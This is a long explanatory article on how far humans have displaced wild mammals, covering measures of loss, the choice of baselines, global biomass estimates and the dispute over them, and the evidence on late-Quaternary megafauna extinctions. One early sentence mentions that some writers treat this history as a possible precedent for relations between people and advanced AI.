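# How far humans have displaced wild animals and habitats, and what the record says as a base rate

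## What is measured, and from which starting point

Humans hunt wild animals, clear the land they live on, and fill much of that land with crops, livestock and towns. A wild species is displaced when it declines in number, loses range or habitat, or goes extinct because humans, their livestock or species they introduced killed its members or took their place. Ecologists, palaeontologists and conservation biologists have all tried to estimate the extent of this displacement.

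Most interest in how far humans have displaced wild animals comes from conservation. Some writers are interested because humans are far better than other animals at shaping the world to their own ends, so what happened to those animals may be a precedent for other encounters between very unequal parties, including one between people and advanced AI.

The answer depends heavily on two choices, which are the kind of loss to count and the date to count from.

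### Five kinds of loss

A species can go extinct, disappear from part of its range, fall in number, lose habitat, or become a smaller share of a total that has grown. People often confuse these, partly because "extinction" is used for more than one of them. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, in its glossary entry *extinction*, applies the word to a species whose individuals have all died, to one that has died out in a particular place or country, and to one so scarce that it no longer plays its ecological part ("functionally extinct"). In what follows, "extinction" without an adjective means that no individual is left anywhere.

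The main register of extinctions is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which categorises each assessed species by its risk of dying out and gives information on its range, population size, habitat and threats. Assessors had covered 175,909 species by July 2026, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). They list a species as Extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, according to the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*. They presume this only after exhaustive surveys across the historic range, at the right seasons and times of day, have found nothing. A species can therefore be gone for years before it is listed as Extinct. A separate category, Extinct in the Wild, covers species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation, or in populations well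 outside their past range.

A species' range is the area where it lives, and a species can lose nearly all of its range without going extinct. Some researchers convert lost range into a number of lost populations. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* does this by assuming that an average mammal or bird population occupies 10,000 square kilometres, so the accuracy of its count depends on that assumption.

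A species' numbers can fall while its range stays the same. *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* (Bhalla and Loring, 2026) points out that a survey that records only whether a species is present will miss this decline. It also describes extinction debt, in which a population has already dropped below the size it needs to sustain itself but takes years or decades to die out.

Habitat is land or water in which a species could live, whether or not it does. Hunting can therefore remove the animals from a forest without reducing their habitat. Clearing land changes the habitat itself, but it does not harm every species. *Historical and projected future range sizes of the world's mammals* includes some species whose ranges grew because farmers replaced vegetation that had not suited them.

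A share is different because it depends on everything else in the total. The usual total is biomass, the combined weight of a group of living things, which researchers calculate by multiplying the number of animals by their average weight. Ecologists often prefer biomass to a head count for comparisons across species. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* (2021) explains that a mouse counts as much as an elephant in a head count, so a plague of mice would make a ruined ecosystem look rich. Biomass is, however, a poor guide to small animals. Some papers give live weight, also called wet weight, and others give only the weight of the carbon in the animals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) converts live weight to carbon by dividing by six, so mistaking one for the other gives an error of about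 sixfold. Weights below are live weights unless otherwise stated.

An invented animal, the sedge deer, shows how much these measures can differ. Each deer weighs 100 kilograms, and the species grazes the wet grassland of ten river valleys. For simplicity, we assume it is the only wild mammal there, so people and their livestock make up the rest of the mammal weight.

| | Valleys with deer | Wet grassland remaining | Number of deer | Deer as share of mammal weight |
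|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before people arrived | 10 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1500 | 7 | 100% | 400,000 | 80% |
| 1850 | 6 | 70% | 200,000 | 50% |
| 1970 | 4 | 50% | 50,000 | 10% |
| Today | 4 | 45% | 60,000 | 5% |

By 1500 hunters had emptied three undrained valleys of deer, so the deer's range had shrunk although their habitat had not. Since 1970 a hunting ban has let the herds grow by a fifth, while their range has stayed the same. Farmers have drained a little more grassland over the same years. The deer's share of mammal weight has halved, because the combined weight of people and livestock rose from 45,000 tonnes to 114,000. An extinction register would show no loss at any point.

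The share in the last column can fall even while the wild population grows, as it did here after 1970, so a falling share does not by itself show displacement. The valleys once held 100,000 tonnes of mammals and now hold 120,000, so cattle have not simply replaced deer kilogram for kilogram. A share describes which animals dominate a place, but measuring what the wild species lost requires their tonnage or their numbers.

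Conservationists have built separate indicators for some of these outcomes. Akçakaya, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *A global indicator of species recovery*, distinguish the Red List Index, which follows extinction risk, from the Living Planet Index, which follows the average proportional change in monitored vertebrate populations. To measure how much of its former place a species still holds, which neither index does, they use IUCN's newer Green Status. Under Green Status, a species has fully recovered only if it is viable and ecologically functional in every part of its original range. Assessors divide the range into units and give each one a weight: 0 if the species is absent, 1 if it is present, 2 if it is viable and 3 if it is also ecologically functional. They add up the weights and divide by the highest possible total. If the sedge deer is viable but too sparse to be functional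 in its four remaining valleys, it scores 8 out of a possible 30, or 27%, even though it may be in no danger of extinction.

### Four baselines

A baseline is the date or condition against which someone measures a loss. Four common baselines in this subject are the time before human arrival, 1500, 1850 and 1970. The deer's surviving population of 60,000 can correctly be described as 94% below its level before people arrived, 85% below its 1500 level, 70% below its 1850 level or 20% above its 1970 level.

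Real assessments mix baselines too. McNellie, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems*, note that the 2019 IPBES global assessment measured some changes from prehistory, others from an "unimpacted" state, and extinctions from the year 1500. A reader who compares such figures directly may be setting thousands of years of change against a few decades.

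The baseline before human arrival is the natural one for estimating how much humans have displaced in total, but it is the hardest to measure. Its date varies by place because people arrived at different times. Global reconstructions of mammal weight often start around 100,000 years ago; for Sumatra, *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* mentions human effects on orangutans from perhaps 30,000 years ago. Nobody counted animals then, so researchers infer abundance from fossils, climate and the densities at which similar animals live today. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes the media and advocacy groups for largely ignoring how uncertain the resulting estimates are.

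*Unshifting the baseline* (Rodrigues, Monsarrat and colleagues, 2019) defines its baseline as the state a population would be in without human actions, which can differ from any state in the past. Suppose a warming climate would have halved a cold-adapted species since the ice age even without people. An ice-age baseline would count that halving as part of the loss, while the counterfactual baseline would count only the decline beyond it.

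The year 1500 matters mostly because the Red List excludes species that died out earlier. Written records also become more useful from about then, though not everywhere. Researchers designing IUCN's recovery assessments proposed 1500 or 1750 as the date for a species' original range. Researchers studying the Tapanuli orangutan's history had no reliable information for either year, so they used 1890, for which they had records of direct sightings.

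A starting point of 1850 comes before most of the growth in industry, farmland and human population. Researchers can reconstruct land use and the numbers of people and livestock for that date reasonably well, but Our World in Data warns that the 1850 estimate for wild mammals is much less certain than the one for humans and livestock.

The Living Planet Index starts in 1970, by which time there were repeated counts for at least some wild populations. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, October 2026) reported that the latest edition still uses that year. A 1970 baseline gives the best evidence on individual populations but leaves out the most history. Choosing a later baseline generally improves the measurements but reduces the share of the loss they cover, and this trade-off seems unavoidable.

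The oldest baseline is not the right one for every purpose. For managing existing ecosystems, McNellie and colleagues prefer to compare a site with the best surviving examples of the same ecosystem, which a land manager can measure. But those examples may already be badly depleted, so using them to estimate how much humans have displaced would hide the earlier loss.

### Shifting baselines

People tend to take the state of nature they grew up with as normal, even if it was already depleted. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. If each generation measures decline from its own youth, it sees only a modest change and misses the total decline. Someone who first visited the sedge deer in 1970 would consider 50,000 normal and 60,000 plenty.

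The evidence for shifting baseline syndrome, in which younger or less experienced people regard a more altered environment as normal, is fairly good but has some gaps. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies containing 77 comparisons between older and younger people, or between more and less experienced ones. In 55 of the 64 comparisons with a clear direction, the older or more experienced group held the higher baseline or perceived more change. But the review counted only the direction of each effect, not its size or statistical significance. Most of the people surveyed were farmers, fishers and others in primary industries, and over half of the comparisons concerned climate. Only five concerned the loss of biodiversity, of which three went the expected way and two were unclear. Many studies also asked how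 much had changed, which is weaker evidence than asking people of different ages what they regard as normal, because older people have had more time to see change.

Scientists can make the same error because of their data. Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, checked when European wildlife monitoring schemes began. About one in eight started before 1950 and about half in 1990 or later, by which time most major human pressures had already passed half their present strength. Europe has some of the oldest and most intensive monitoring in the world, so the problem is presumably worse elsewhere. Bhalla and Loring add that many conservation projects set their baseline with a single survey at the start, which makes it noisy as well as late. Each new project can then report a gain over its own starting point while the region as a whole keeps declining.

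*Historical ecology reveals the "surprising" direction and extent of shifting baselines*, a study of the Florida manatee, notes that baselines also sometimes shift in a way that leads people to overestimate what a species has lost. An early baseline therefore needs evidence just as a recent one does.

### Kinds of evidence, and what a base rate is

No single method covers all five outcomes or all four dates. Estimates of total weight rest on counts for a minority of species and on models for the rest. Fossils and archaeological remains show that an animal lived at a place and roughly when, but researchers must infer how many there were and what killed them. Satellites and maps show land cover directly, but researchers must also infer which animals live under the canopy. Repeated counts are direct evidence of change at the monitored sites, and global estimates require statistical extrapolation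 from those sites. An extinction record usually rests on searches that failed to find the species. Studies of recovery can document a population's return, but attributing it to a hunting ban or a reserve requires an estimate of what would have happened without that measure.

Using such evidence as a precedent requires two more ideas, the reference class and the base rate. Suppose a homeowner wants to know whether her builder will finish a new kitchen on time, and she learns that he finished 14 of his last 20 kitchens late. Those 20 kitchens are her reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class, so the base rate for finishing late is 14 in 20, or 70%.

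The base rate depends on which jobs she counts, what she means by "late", and how she heard about the jobs. If she counts all 100 of the builder's jobs, including small repairs, and he was late on 30, the rate falls from 70% to 30%. If "late" means more than a month late, it may fall much further. And if she heard about the kitchens only from neighbours with a complaint, the 70% is weak evidence about his work in general.

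The same choices arise with wild species. A case might be a species, a population, or the arrival of people on one island, and the outcome might be any of the five. The sedge deer counts as a survivor if the outcome is extinction, but not if it is the loss of more than half the animals since people arrived. The baseline also affects the reference class. A tally of extinctions among the species alive in 1500 leaves out every species that people wiped out before then, so it is a base rate for species that survived earlier encounters with people.

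## Estimates of the weight of wild mammals, today and since 1850

By a widely quoted estimate, wild mammals make up about 5% of the combined weight of all mammals, and humans and their domesticated mammals make up the other 95%. Most of the work behind this figure comes from one laboratory, Ron Milo's at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. The work combines population counts of very uneven quality with a statistical model for the species that nobody has counted.

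### How the 2023 estimate works

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, began by collecting estimates of the total population of 392 land species. According to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025), 382 of these estimates came from IUCN's Red List assessments. The other ten species, including two kangaroos, had no Red List total, but the researchers expected them to be among the heaviest, so they used government reports and similar sources. The 392 species are about 6% of the species in the analysis but account for about 55% of the weight.

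The researchers assume that 60% of any population are adults and that an adult weighs twice as much as a juvenile, so the average animal of a counted species weighs 80% as much as an adult. The 45 million white-tailed deer of the Americas, at an average of about 60 kilograms each, weigh 2.7 million tonnes in total.

The uncounted species take more steps, which James Clark, in *The most abundant mammals on Earth* (2023), sets out:

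1. Divide the population of each counted species by the area of its range, which gives a density in animals per square kilometre.
2. Fit a regression that relates density to traits researchers know for nearly every mammal: body mass, range size, Red List category, taxonomic order, generation time and position in the food chain. (For the smallest mammals the model leaves out range size.)
3. Use the fitted relation to predict a density for each of the 4,805 uncounted species.
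4. Multiply that density by the species' range to get a number of animals, and multiply the number by average body weight.

Suppose an uncounted antelope has an adult weight of 20 kilograms and a mapped range of 50,000 square kilometres, and the model predicts two animals per square kilometre. That makes 100,000 antelopes at an average of 16 kilograms, or 1,600 tonnes. If the antelope lives in only half of its mapped range, the estimate is twice the true weight.

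Greenspoon's group estimated a total of about 20 Mt of wild land mammals (95% confidence interval 13 to 38 Mt), or about 3 kilograms for each living person. They put wild marine mammals at about 40 Mt (20 to 80), more than half of it baleen whales, the group that includes blue, fin and humpback whales. They put livestock at about 630 Mt and humans at about 390 Mt. Wild mammals therefore make up 60 Mt of the 1,080 Mt total, or 5.6%, and wild land mammals make up 20 Mt of the 1,040 Mt on land, or 1.9%.

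The figures for humans and livestock are much firmer, since governments count both. According to Our World in Data, the human figure is the UN's population estimate multiplied by 50 kilograms, and the livestock figure is UN farm statistics multiplied by a typical weight for each animal in each region. But even small errors in these figures are large compared with the wild total. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) uses 54 kilograms per person and gets 430 Mt of humans. That is 40 Mt more than the other human figure, which also comes from Milo's laboratory, and the difference is twice the weight of all wild land mammals.

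*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) gives older estimates that are still in circulation. It puts the carbon in livestock at about 100 Mt, in humans at 60 Mt and in wild mammals at 7 Mt, or 4% of the total. Multiplying by six to convert carbon to live weight gives about 18 Mt of wild mammals on land and 24 Mt at sea. By 2023 the land estimate had barely changed, while the marine estimate had risen by two thirds. That rise reflects a revised estimate rather than a recovery of whales since 2018.

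Bar-On and colleagues also found that poultry weighed two to three times as much as wild birds. This result is much weaker than the one for mammals because their estimates for wild birds varied widely. One method gave 24 Mt and another gave 5 Mt, so they used the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is 11 Mt. With about 30 Mt of poultry, wild birds would make up 44% of all bird weight by the first method and 14% by the second. Rosenberg and colleagues now estimate that wild birds weigh only about 3 Mt. Poultry outweigh wild birds in all of these estimates, but the size of the gap depends mostly on the method.

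### The dispute over population totals

The most serious challenge to the 20 Mt estimate came in 2024 from Luca Santini and two fellow ecologists. They objected to the use of Red List totals, which assessors compile to judge extinction risk, often by adding up scattered local estimates, some of them guesses. The counted species are also unrepresentative of mammals as a whole. Threatened species make up 60% of them but only 27% of all mammals, and hoofed mammals make up 40% of them but about 5% of all mammals. The model includes Red List category partly to correct for the excess of threatened species. The critics replied that this does not work well, since most threatened mammals are classed that way because their ranges are small or shrinking, and range size and decline are poor guides to how densely the animals live within those ranges.

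They then tested the original method on 159 species whose densities field researchers had measured. Multiplying those densities by the area of each species' range gave a total of 52 Mt, about 5.5 times the 9.4 Mt from the original method.

Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, argue mainly that the field densities are the worse guide. Researchers tend to study a species where it is abundant, so the density at a study site is usually higher than the average across the species' range. Many of the measurements also date from as far back as 1970, and some of the populations have declined sharply since.

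They checked the method of multiplying field density by range against two species that experts monitor closely. For the blue wildebeest, it gives ten times the number that experts have agreed on for years. For the eastern grey kangaroo, it gives about half a billion animals, or twenty for every person in Australia. When Greenspoon's group repeated the critics' calculation, they found that about 85% of the higher total came from ten species, all large and heavily surveyed.

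These checks seem fairly damaging to the 52 Mt figure, and they also allow a rough estimate of how much of the criticism still holds. Greenspoon's group got 55 Mt when they repeated the calculation, with species outside the top ten accounting for about 8 Mt. Suppose we accept the expert counts for the top ten and the field densities for the other species. The ten cannot weigh more than 9.4 Mt, the original method's total for the whole set, so the new total is at most about 18 Mt. This reduces the gap from 5.5-fold to less than twofold, and an error of that size would put wild land mammals at or below the top of the published interval.

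The original estimate of 22 million eastern grey kangaroos may well be too low, though. Our World in Data points out that the number dates from 2011 and covers only the areas where Australia allows commercial harvesting. The true figure is still surely far below half a billion. Even for well-known animals, estimates can change a lot when they are re-examined. Between 2023 and 2025, the group cut its estimate of the world's wild boar from 30 million to 20 million.

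Greenspoon and colleagues accept that their figures for single species may be far off, but say that the total, which sums thousands of species, is much more reliable. Clark thinks it unlikely that the errors "wash out". Who is right depends on whether the errors are random or mostly in the same direction. Suppose a hundred species each weigh 0.2 Mt in total, and each estimate is off by about half, some high and some low at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total of 20 Mt is off by only about 5%. But if every survey misses half of the animals, the total is too low by half, no matter how many species it includes.

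Clark gives reasons to expect shared errors. Surveyors can count elephants from the air in the dry season, but white-tailed deer avoid the places and hours that observers favour. The camera traps that record such animals measure their activity, not their number per square kilometre. Even the elephant surveys come from parks and reserves, and the Red List material behind them mixes aerial counts, dung counts and guesses. The published interval of 13 to 38 Mt is much wider than random errors alone would produce, so it presumably allows for some shared error, though not for a fivefold one.

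Santini's group also said they could not reproduce the figures for seven of the ten heaviest marine mammals. Greenspoon's group rechecked the figures, found a few small mistakes, and reported that correcting them changed the marine total by less than 1%.

On balance, 20 Mt looks more likely to be too low than too high, but probably not by a factor of five.

### How far the share could move

The dispute changes the wild share of mammal weight less than one might expect. In the table below, humans and livestock stay at 1,020 Mt and only the wild figures change.

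| Assumption | Wild land mammals | Wild marine mammals | Wild share on land | Wild share of all mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the low end of their intervals | 13 Mt | 20 Mt | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Central estimates | 20 Mt | 40 Mt | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Both at the high end | 38 Mt | 80 Mt | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Land estimate 5.5 times too low | 110 Mt | 40 Mt | 9.7% | 12.8% |

The last row applies the 5.5-fold difference that Santini's group found for 159 species to every wild land mammal. The group did not claim that the difference holds that widely, and the wildebeest and kangaroo checks are evidence against it, so the row only illustrates an extreme case. Even then, humans and their animals make up more than nine tenths of the mammal weight on land. For wild land mammals to make up half, the 2023 estimate would have to be about fifty times too low.

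Our World in Data concludes that the wild share could shift by a few percentage points but would remain far below 10%. This is right for land mammals within the published interval but a little overstated for all mammals, since combining the high ends of the two intervals gives slightly more than 10%.

### Changes since 1850

In 2025 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, which reconstructs the weight of mammals back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives the main result as a 70% fall in the weight of wild mammals, from about 200 Mt to about 60 Mt. The publisher's release, Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025), says only that the fall was "more than half". Rounding may explain some of the difference, since the separate 1850 figures for land and sea add up to 180 Mt.

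| | 1850 | Today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild marine mammals | 130 Mt | 40 Mt | −69% |
| Wild land mammals | 50 Mt | 20 Mt | −60% |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 Mt | 1,100 Mt | +450% |
| Wild share of all mammals | 47% | 5% | |

Marine mammals account for three quarters of the lost weight, 90 Mt out of 120. People hunted them, rather than displacing them with livestock or farmland. Nature Asia names blue, humpback, fin and sperm whales as the main part of the decline. The captions in the American edition of the Weizmann Institute release date most of it to the middle of the twentieth century, when industrial fleets hunted the great whales. Governments began to restrict the hunt in the 1960s, and a full ban on commercial hunting of great whales followed in 1986. Today's 40 Mt of marine mammals includes a partial recovery.

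Nobody surveyed whales in 1850, so researchers have to estimate how many there were. An earlier study, *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, made its own estimate of the total weight of marine mammals before whaling. For most whales, it used published reconstructions of historical numbers. For other heavily hunted species, it used the higher of the available abundance estimates, the upper end of a confidence interval, or expert opinion. For 47 species, it had only current numbers and assumed no change. Using high values raises the past total and assuming no change lowers it. On balance, the paper describes its total as more likely to be too low than too high.

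Two estimates from Milo's laboratory agree quite well on the weight of marine mammals before intense whaling. Bar-On and colleagues estimated about 20 Mt of carbon, or 120 Mt of live weight, close to the 2025 estimate of 130 Mt. But Bar-On and colleagues reported a fivefold decline, whereas the 2025 figures imply roughly a threefold one. Nearly all of that difference comes from the estimates of how many marine mammals there are now. The loss of most marine mammal weight therefore seems well supported, but the exact fraction lost is uncertain.

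The figure for land is less certain. The reconstruction used UN population data and HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, for humans and livestock, but no comparable record exists for wild mammals. According to the Weizmann release, African elephants in 1850 weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today, which is 20 Mt. That would be nearly seven million elephants at about 3 tonnes each, the average weight that the 2023 estimate implies for a savanna elephant. All elephants together now weigh under 2 Mt. On these rounded numbers, elephants account for about 18 of the 30 Mt that land mammals lost, and the rest of the land mammals declined by only about 40%. A large error in the 1850 elephant estimate would therefore make the estimated 60% decline on land badly wrong too.

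The dispute over Red List totals also affects the estimated decline since 1850, and more than it affects the share. If the same method understates wild mammals by the same factor at both dates, the percentage decline is unchanged. If only the present figure is too low, correcting it shrinks the decline quickly. With 38 Mt today instead of 20, the fall from 50 Mt would be 24%. With 110 Mt, the total would have more than doubled since 1850, which is very hard to reconcile with the known collapse of elephants and other large animals. Anyone who adopts the higher present-day figure therefore has to raise the 1850 figure as well.

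The series starts in 1850, when people had already wiped out or reduced many large land mammals, so 50 Mt was a depleted total. Industrial whaling came later. This is partly why most of the losses in the series are at sea.

### Growth in livestock and the falling share

Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that the wild share of total mammal weight fell from around half in 1850 to about 5% in 2020. The weight of wild mammals fell by about two thirds. Their share fell further, by about nine tenths, because the combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals grew.

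The growth of humans and their animals lowered the wild share of mammal weight more than the loss of wild mammals did. If wild mammals had stayed at 180 Mt while humans and their animals grew from 200 Mt to 1,100 Mt, the wild share would have dropped from 47% to 14%. If wild mammals had fallen to 60 Mt while humans and their animals stayed at 200 Mt, it would have dropped only to 23%.

As in the sedge deer's valleys, only part of that growth came at the expense of wild animals, which lost habitat to pasture and cropland. According to Our World in Data, people also added energy to the system through fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer and more productive crops, so the land now supports about four times as much mammal weight as in 1850.

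### What weight leaves out

Large animals dominate any total by weight. Bats (about 56 billion) and rodents (about 25 billion) are by far the most numerous wild mammals, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. Weizmann Institute's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023) reports that bats are two thirds of all wild mammals by head count and a fifth of land mammal species, but only about a tenth of the weight on land. If half of the world's bats died, the total weight of wild land mammals would fall by about 5%, well within the estimate's margin of error.

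Rare species barely affect the total weight of wild mammals. The Malagasy giant rat came up in the exchange with Santini's group because the Red List had updated its population after Greenspoon's group collected their data. The update cut the species' estimated weight from about 50 tonnes to about 5. A tenfold difference in numbers could decide whether the rat survives, but it changes the world total by less than 0.001%. Total weight is close to useless as a warning of extinction, because a rare species can disappear without noticeably changing it.

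Species that do well around people create the opposite problem, because their weight makes the total understate the losses of other species. Ten species make up about 40% of the weight of wild land mammals. White-tailed deer alone are 12% and wild boar another 8%, and both are abundant partly because people have killed off many of the wolves and other predators that used to eat them. Carnivores are now only about 3% of the total. Part of the surviving 20 Mt is therefore a by-product of displacement. A tonne of extra deer offsets a tonne of lost elephant in the sum, though few ecologists would regard the two as equivalent.

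Rosenberg and colleagues in Milo's laboratory also multiplied the weight of each group by the distance it travels in a year, and called the result biomass movement. The human total is about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, mostly in cars and on motorcycles. Wild land mammals other than bats total about 30 billion, and all wild mammals, birds, insects and other arthropods on land total about 100 billion, with roughly a threefold uncertainty. Humans therefore move about forty times as much biomass as all wild land animals, and probably exceed them by walking alone. Marine animals have a larger total than humans, about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, but fishing and whaling have reduced it from about 80,000 billion in 1850.

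The marine decline in that study is evidence of displacement because it results from the removal of fish and whales. The forty-fold comparison on land is much weaker evidence because most of the difference reflects the invention of engines. A person who drives to work instead of walking increases human biomass movement without displacing any animals, unless the road displaced some.

All of these shares also cover only mammals, or in one case birds, but other animals make up most animal weight. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all animals contain about 2,000 Mt of carbon, with about half in arthropods and about a third in fish. Humans and their livestock together account for only about 8%. They outweigh all other vertebrates except fish, but Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that wild land animals, including insects and other invertebrates, weigh about ten times as much as humans.

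## Fossil and archaeological evidence of losses before 1500

Most of the largest land mammals had been extinct for about ten thousand years or more by 1850, the starting year of the reconstruction from Milo's laboratory. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and wombat relatives as heavy as a rhinoceros died out in the late Quaternary, roughly the last 130,000 years. Palaeontologists call such animals megafauna, usually meaning species above about 45 kilograms. Researchers still disagree about why they died out and how much the living herds weighed.

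### Dating an extinction

To test whether people caused an extinction, researchers need to know when people reached a region and when the species died out there. They have to estimate these dates from the oldest known trace of people and the youngest known fossil of the species. Because both kinds of remains are rare, people almost certainly arrived before the oldest known trace, and the species almost certainly survived past the youngest known fossil.

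Both errors shorten the apparent overlap between people and animals. Suppose people entered a valley 50,000 years ago and giant kangaroos lived there until 40,000 years ago. If the oldest known campsite is 46,000 years old and the youngest known kangaroo bone is 47,000 years old, the kangaroos seem to have died out 1,000 years before people arrived, although the two shared the valley for 10,000 years.

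Radiocarbon dating works back to about 50,000 years, but most of Australia's losses fall between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Researchers there therefore also use methods such as luminescence, which estimates when buried sand grains were last exposed to sunlight. Estimates of human arrival in Australia range from 44,000 to 72,000 years ago, according to Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022), so people came either well before the extinctions or in the middle of them. The article also mentions that one way to estimate arrival dates is to track when the large mammals disappeared. Such a date cannot help to test whether people were responsible, because the method assumes that they were.

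Some newer evidence comes from fungal spores and DNA rather than bones. Certain fungi grow on the dung of large herbivores, so their spores in lake mud show when the herds thinned out, which may be long before the last animal died. DNA in Arctic soil indicates that some species went extinct later than previously thought, and that woolly mammoths survived on the mainland well into the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,700 years ago.

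### Losses on each continent

*Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008) provides the most widely used continental figures. They count genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals above 44 kilograms. The arrival dates below are one set of estimates that Our World in Data compiled.

| | Genera lost | Share lost | Main period of loss (years ago) | Arrival of modern humans (years ago) |
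|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% | Scattered, few dated | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 | 40,000–48,000 (Europe) |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% | 13,500–11,500 | 12,000–20,000 |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% | 12,000–8,000 | 8,000–16,000 |
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% | 50,000–40,000 | 44,000–65,000 |

These counts include genera that survived on another continent, such as horses, which died out in North America but not in Eurasia. Worldwide, about two thirds of the genera and about half of the species disappeared, with at least 178 species extinct and 183 surviving.

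The share of species lost depends heavily on the size cut-off. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 of 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more died out, or 81%. The Americas lost most of their large mammals, but the losses were much smaller as a share of mammals of all sizes. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports that North America lost 11.5% of its non-flying land mammal species between 20,000 and 10,000 years ago, and South America lost 9.7%.

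Africa, where humans evolved, lost the least. The usual explanation is that African animals had millions of years to adapt to humans as their hunting slowly improved, while the first humans that animals in Australia and the Americas met were already skilled hunters. Svenning and colleagues accept this but say it is unclear what form the adaptation took. Another possibility is that Africa's most vulnerable species had already died out. Smith and colleagues found that African mammals of 125,000 years ago were on average only about half as heavy as those of Eurasia and the Americas, although a continent that size should have had heavier ones. If earlier human species had wiped out the largest species, Africa's 21% is low partly because the count starts too late. There is fairly little evidence for this, though, and some researchers attribute the earlier African losses to climate.

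### Size bias

Smith's group tested whether extinctions had always mainly affected large mammals. They divided the past 125,000 years into four periods and the previous 65 million into intervals of a million years. For each period and interval, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of extinction change with body weight. The coefficient is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds for every tenfold increase in weight. A coefficient of 0 means size makes no difference, and a coefficient of 1 means a 100-kilogram species has about 2.7 times the odds of extinction of a 10-kilogram species.

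Body size made no significant difference to extinction risk in most of the earlier intervals, and in none was extinction as strongly biased towards large mammals as in the late Quaternary. In the recent periods, the species that died out were typically a hundred to a thousand times heavier than those that survived. The average weight of a North American land mammal species fell from 98 kilograms to 7.6. The group also found no link between temperature change and size bias over the 65 million years.

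In the long fossil record, large mammals were not especially likely to die out during earlier climate changes. This is evidence against the idea that their slow breeding makes them go first whatever the cause. However, a brief episode of size-biased extinction could go undetected in an interval of a million years. Pooling the recent extinctions into a single event, as a future palaeontologist would see them, partly addresses this weakness, and that event was still by far the most size-selective in the record.

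### Humans or climate

If people were the main cause, extinctions should follow their arrival in each place, and so happen at different times. They should be worst among large, slow-breeding species and where animals had never encountered humans. If climate was the main cause, extinctions should cluster at times of severe climate change and be worst where the climate changed most. Earlier ice ages should have caused similar extinctions.

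Earlier ice ages did not cause comparable losses of large animals, although Svenning and colleagues point out that several were at least as severe as the last one, with equally abrupt climate swings. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and vanished from both only at the end of the last ice age. Losses were also heavy in places where the climate was fairly stable, such as California and southern Australia, and most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical regions, not on the cold steppe.

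Human and climatic causes are hardest to separate in the Americas, because people arrived there as the ice age was ending. Barnosky attributes the loss of large mammals to growing human numbers combined with a temporary drop in plant growth. Spores of dung fungi show that herbivores in eastern North America declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the cold snap that some researchers blame. Mastodon tusks also weigh against a climatic cause, because they show the animals maturing earlier in the last thousand years before they died out, which underfed animals do not do.

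*Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analysed 659 fossil ages and found no link between the losses and dry or unstable climates, but it put the disappearance about 13,500 years after people arrived. That gap rules out a quick slaughter but not hunting, because even a tiny excess of deaths over births can eliminate a species over such a long time. If a species starts with a million animals and deaths exceed births by 0.1% of the population each year, the last animal dies after about 13,800 years, and no hunter would notice the decline. The long overlap does weaken the argument from timing, because extinctions that can come at any point in 13,500 years are easier to match with an arrival by chance.

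Global statistical studies have mostly favoured a human cause. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses of mammals weighing 10 kilograms or more country by country, and found that severity depended mainly on each place's human history. Rhys Lemoine and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 and found that climate played a negligible role. However, *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* compared five landmasses and found that models with both human arrival and climate fitted best.

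In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) studied the surviving species instead. An animal has two copies of its genome, one from each parent, and the differences between them at any stretch of DNA indicate how long ago the copies had a common ancestor. The larger the population, the older that ancestor tends to be, so the spread of these ages across a single genome gives a rough history of the species' numbers.

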